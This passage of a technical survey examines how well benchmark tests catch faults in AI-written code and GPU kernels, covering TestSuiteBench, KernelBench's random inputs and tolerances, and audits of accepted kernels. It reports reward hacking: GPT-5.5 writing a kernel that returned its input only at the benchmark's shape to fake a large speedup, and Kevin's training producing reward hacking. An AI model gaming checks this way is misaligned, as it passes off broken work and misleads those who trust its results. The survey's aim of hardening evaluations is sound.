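Jain and colleagues built a benchmark of 246 tasks from 9,825 candidate functions, with an average of 11.5 tests per task. The tests cover 92.2% of the branches in the original functions. The team selected for high coverage and inspected the problems by hand, so an automatic pipeline would probably produce weaker tests.

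### Missing combinations in application tests

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) evaluated how well coding agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source applications. These are command-line programs rather than libraries, but they also have many interacting features. Each agent received a detailed specification but not the program itself. The benchmark then ran the tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each breaking one requirement.

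| Agent's model | Faults caught (%) | Valid tests (%) | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the agents wrote the program from the same specification. The best models could evidently implement most of the required behavior but not test it.

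Many test suites lacked the combinations of inputs needed to expose a fault. For example, a code-search program accepts several files, and one faulty version ignores the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Another faulty version ignores `await` expressions in JavaScript when the user names no file. Claude Opus 5 tested `await` only in Python, and always with a named file.

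A generator program could try such combinations with little compute. If a fault appears only when three particular choices occur together, and a generator makes each one independently with a one in ten chance, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of hitting the combination. The expected outputs would have to come from a reference program. Access to a reference program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of faults caught only from 37.7% to 38.1%, but the agent was still writing individual tests rather than a generator.

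The percentages probably understate how well the suites would catch ordinary mistakes, because Egashira and colleagues refined the faults until most failed only one reference test. But the specifications were much better than what most libraries offer. On 30 applications, replacing these specifications with the developers' own documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Random tensors in KernelBench

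Numerical libraries seem easier to test because their inputs are mostly *tensors*, arrays of numbers that a generator can fill at random. *KernelBench* (2025) tests whether models can write fast *kernels*, programs that run on a graphics processor. Each of its 250 problems has a reference solution in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The benchmark runs the kernel and the reference on five random inputs of one fixed shape, and accepts the kernel if every output number differs from the reference by at most 0.01 plus 1% of the number's size.

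The choice of five inputs came from an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed on all 100 random inputs, 19 gave wrong values on all 100, and the rest failed in other ways, such as not compiling. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so five seemed enough.

Changing the kind of test input can expose more problems than adding inputs from the same distribution. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 published kernels written by AI systems. Five ordinary random inputs exposed problems in 177 of them, and 32 such inputs exposed problems in 179. When the 32 inputs instead contained zeros, extreme magnitudes and other boundary values, they exposed problems in 309.

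KernelBench typically draws its test inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, which hides whole classes of mistakes. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves these inputs unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had exploited this with a kernel that simply returned its input and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

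The tolerance can hide even larger errors. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In one problem the list has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel returning only zeros passes, because the tolerance is about 4,000 times the average correct answer.

Fixed shapes hide further bugs. Suppose a softmax kernel processes 128 numbers at a time, fills any incomplete block with zeros, and mistakenly includes them in the sum. A list of 256 numbers fills two blocks exactly, so the result is correct. For a list of three zeros, each output should be 1/3, but the 125 extra zeros make it 1/128. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared input strategies on two softmax kernels with bugs of this type. Lengths of 128, 256 and 512 never exposed either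 bug, while lengths of 1, 3 and 7 exposed one in every test and the other in 62% of tests.

New shapes would not have caught GPT-5.5's shortcut, however, because the kernel returned its input only when the shape matched the benchmark's and otherwise computed ReLU correctly. A test can catch this only with negative numbers in the original shape, which *KernelBench-Verified* supplies by multiplying the standard inputs by −1. A good suite therefore has to vary both values and shapes, and include unusual values in the standard shape.

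### Choosing inputs without rejecting correct kernels

To measure how much the official inputs miss, Du and colleagues planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 problems. They counted only the 7,384 faults for which they had found a valid input that exposes them. KernelBench's five inputs missed 16.9%, with large differences between types of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
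| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 8.7 |
| Indexing | Swapped rows and columns | 14.4 |
| Semantic | Wrong choice between equal values | 14.9 |
| Boundary | Missing last block | 22.9 |
| Synchronization | Not waiting for other threads | 27.8 |
| Precision | Storing results with too few digits | 78.6 |

Choosing two inputs per problem with a greedy method raised the share of faults caught from 83.1% to 98.0%. When the team chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the share was still 94.8%. The method typically chose one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness.

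Harsher inputs can make correct code fail a test, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore disagree by more than the tolerance. Such inputs are not valid tests, although no problem statement rules them out.

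*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives a recipe for generating test inputs with numbers of widely varying size. In Sarkar's own test, it rejected none of 16 correct kernels. When Du and colleagues tested it on a larger set of faults, it caught 86.2% of them but rejected correct kernels 107 times. The results may not conflict, since Sarkar set a separate tolerance for each operation, and Du and colleagues had to reconstruct the recipe from the paper.

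Special values cause a similar problem. In Sarkar's comparison of strategies, inputs that included infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) exposed seeded bugs in 99% of tests but also made correct kernels fail in 94%. These false alarms occurred because the checker rejected every NaN in the output, even when the reference solution produced the same one. Inputs with small, unusual shapes exposed bugs in 78% of tests and caused no false alarms.

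Recent projects combine several kinds of input. *RESOLVE* (2026) draws tensors from ten families of distributions, including some that produce sparse values or ties. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reruns each kernel on new shapes and extreme values and repeats this check with 16 random seeds before submitting the kernel.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

Some bugs are nearly impossible to find by random testing. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that should add up 64 numbers but adds only 32. Random inputs almost always produce strongly negative sums, which the next step maps to almost zero, so the bug barely affects the output. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005.

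DIRIGO picks one output number and derives a formula for it from each program. A solver then searches for an input on which the formulas differ. DIRIGO found errors in 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's check. It treats numbers as exact, so it can't find rounding problems.

Other audits report much higher shares:

| Audit | Accepted kernels | Share with a problem (%) | What counts as a problem |
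|---|---|---|---|
| Biberstein and colleagues | 6,988 | 8.6 | A different result on some input, ignoring rounding |
| Li and colleagues | 548 | 24.8 | A different result or side effect at standard precision |
| Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* | 2,638 | 39.5 | Failure of a check that involves no tolerance |

The audits cover different kernels and acceptance checks, but much of the gap comes from what each team considers a valid input. Most of the kernels that Shah and Shrestha fault turn a NaN or an infinity into an ordinary number. Without the check for this behavior, the share of kernels they fault falls to 8.7%. They argue that a replacement for a PyTorch function should treat these values as PyTorch does, but concede that a kernel's author may never have intended to support them.

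Counting another 362 of the 548 kernels in *KernelMutate* would also raise its figure from 24.8% to 90.9%. These kernels showed problems only on lower-precision numbers, mostly because they would not run, and nobody had established that they were meant to support such numbers. Some of the 24.8% are debatable too. One kernel returns the right result for ReLU but overwrites the caller's tensor, which matters only if the caller still needs the original.

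### No direct comparison of rewards

Developers already use KernelBench results as a training reward. Du and colleagues cite Kevin, a model trained this way, whose training led to reward hacking. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model that learned to fix reported issues in whole repositories, where each repository's own test suite checked the fixes.

These studies don't show how much generated inputs improve a model trained on library code, because none of them compares otherwise identical models trained with and without those inputs. The kernel audits measure which faults the inputs catch, while R2E and *TestSuiteBench* evaluate existing models.

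Zhang measured a small effect on MBPP, where mistakes seemed specific to each problem, but this result may not carry over to library code. Many KernelBench problems share the same narrow range of inputs, so a model that learns to skip handling negative numbers could collect rewards on all of them. A good test would be to train one model on KernelBench with the five official inputs and another with the two chosen ones.
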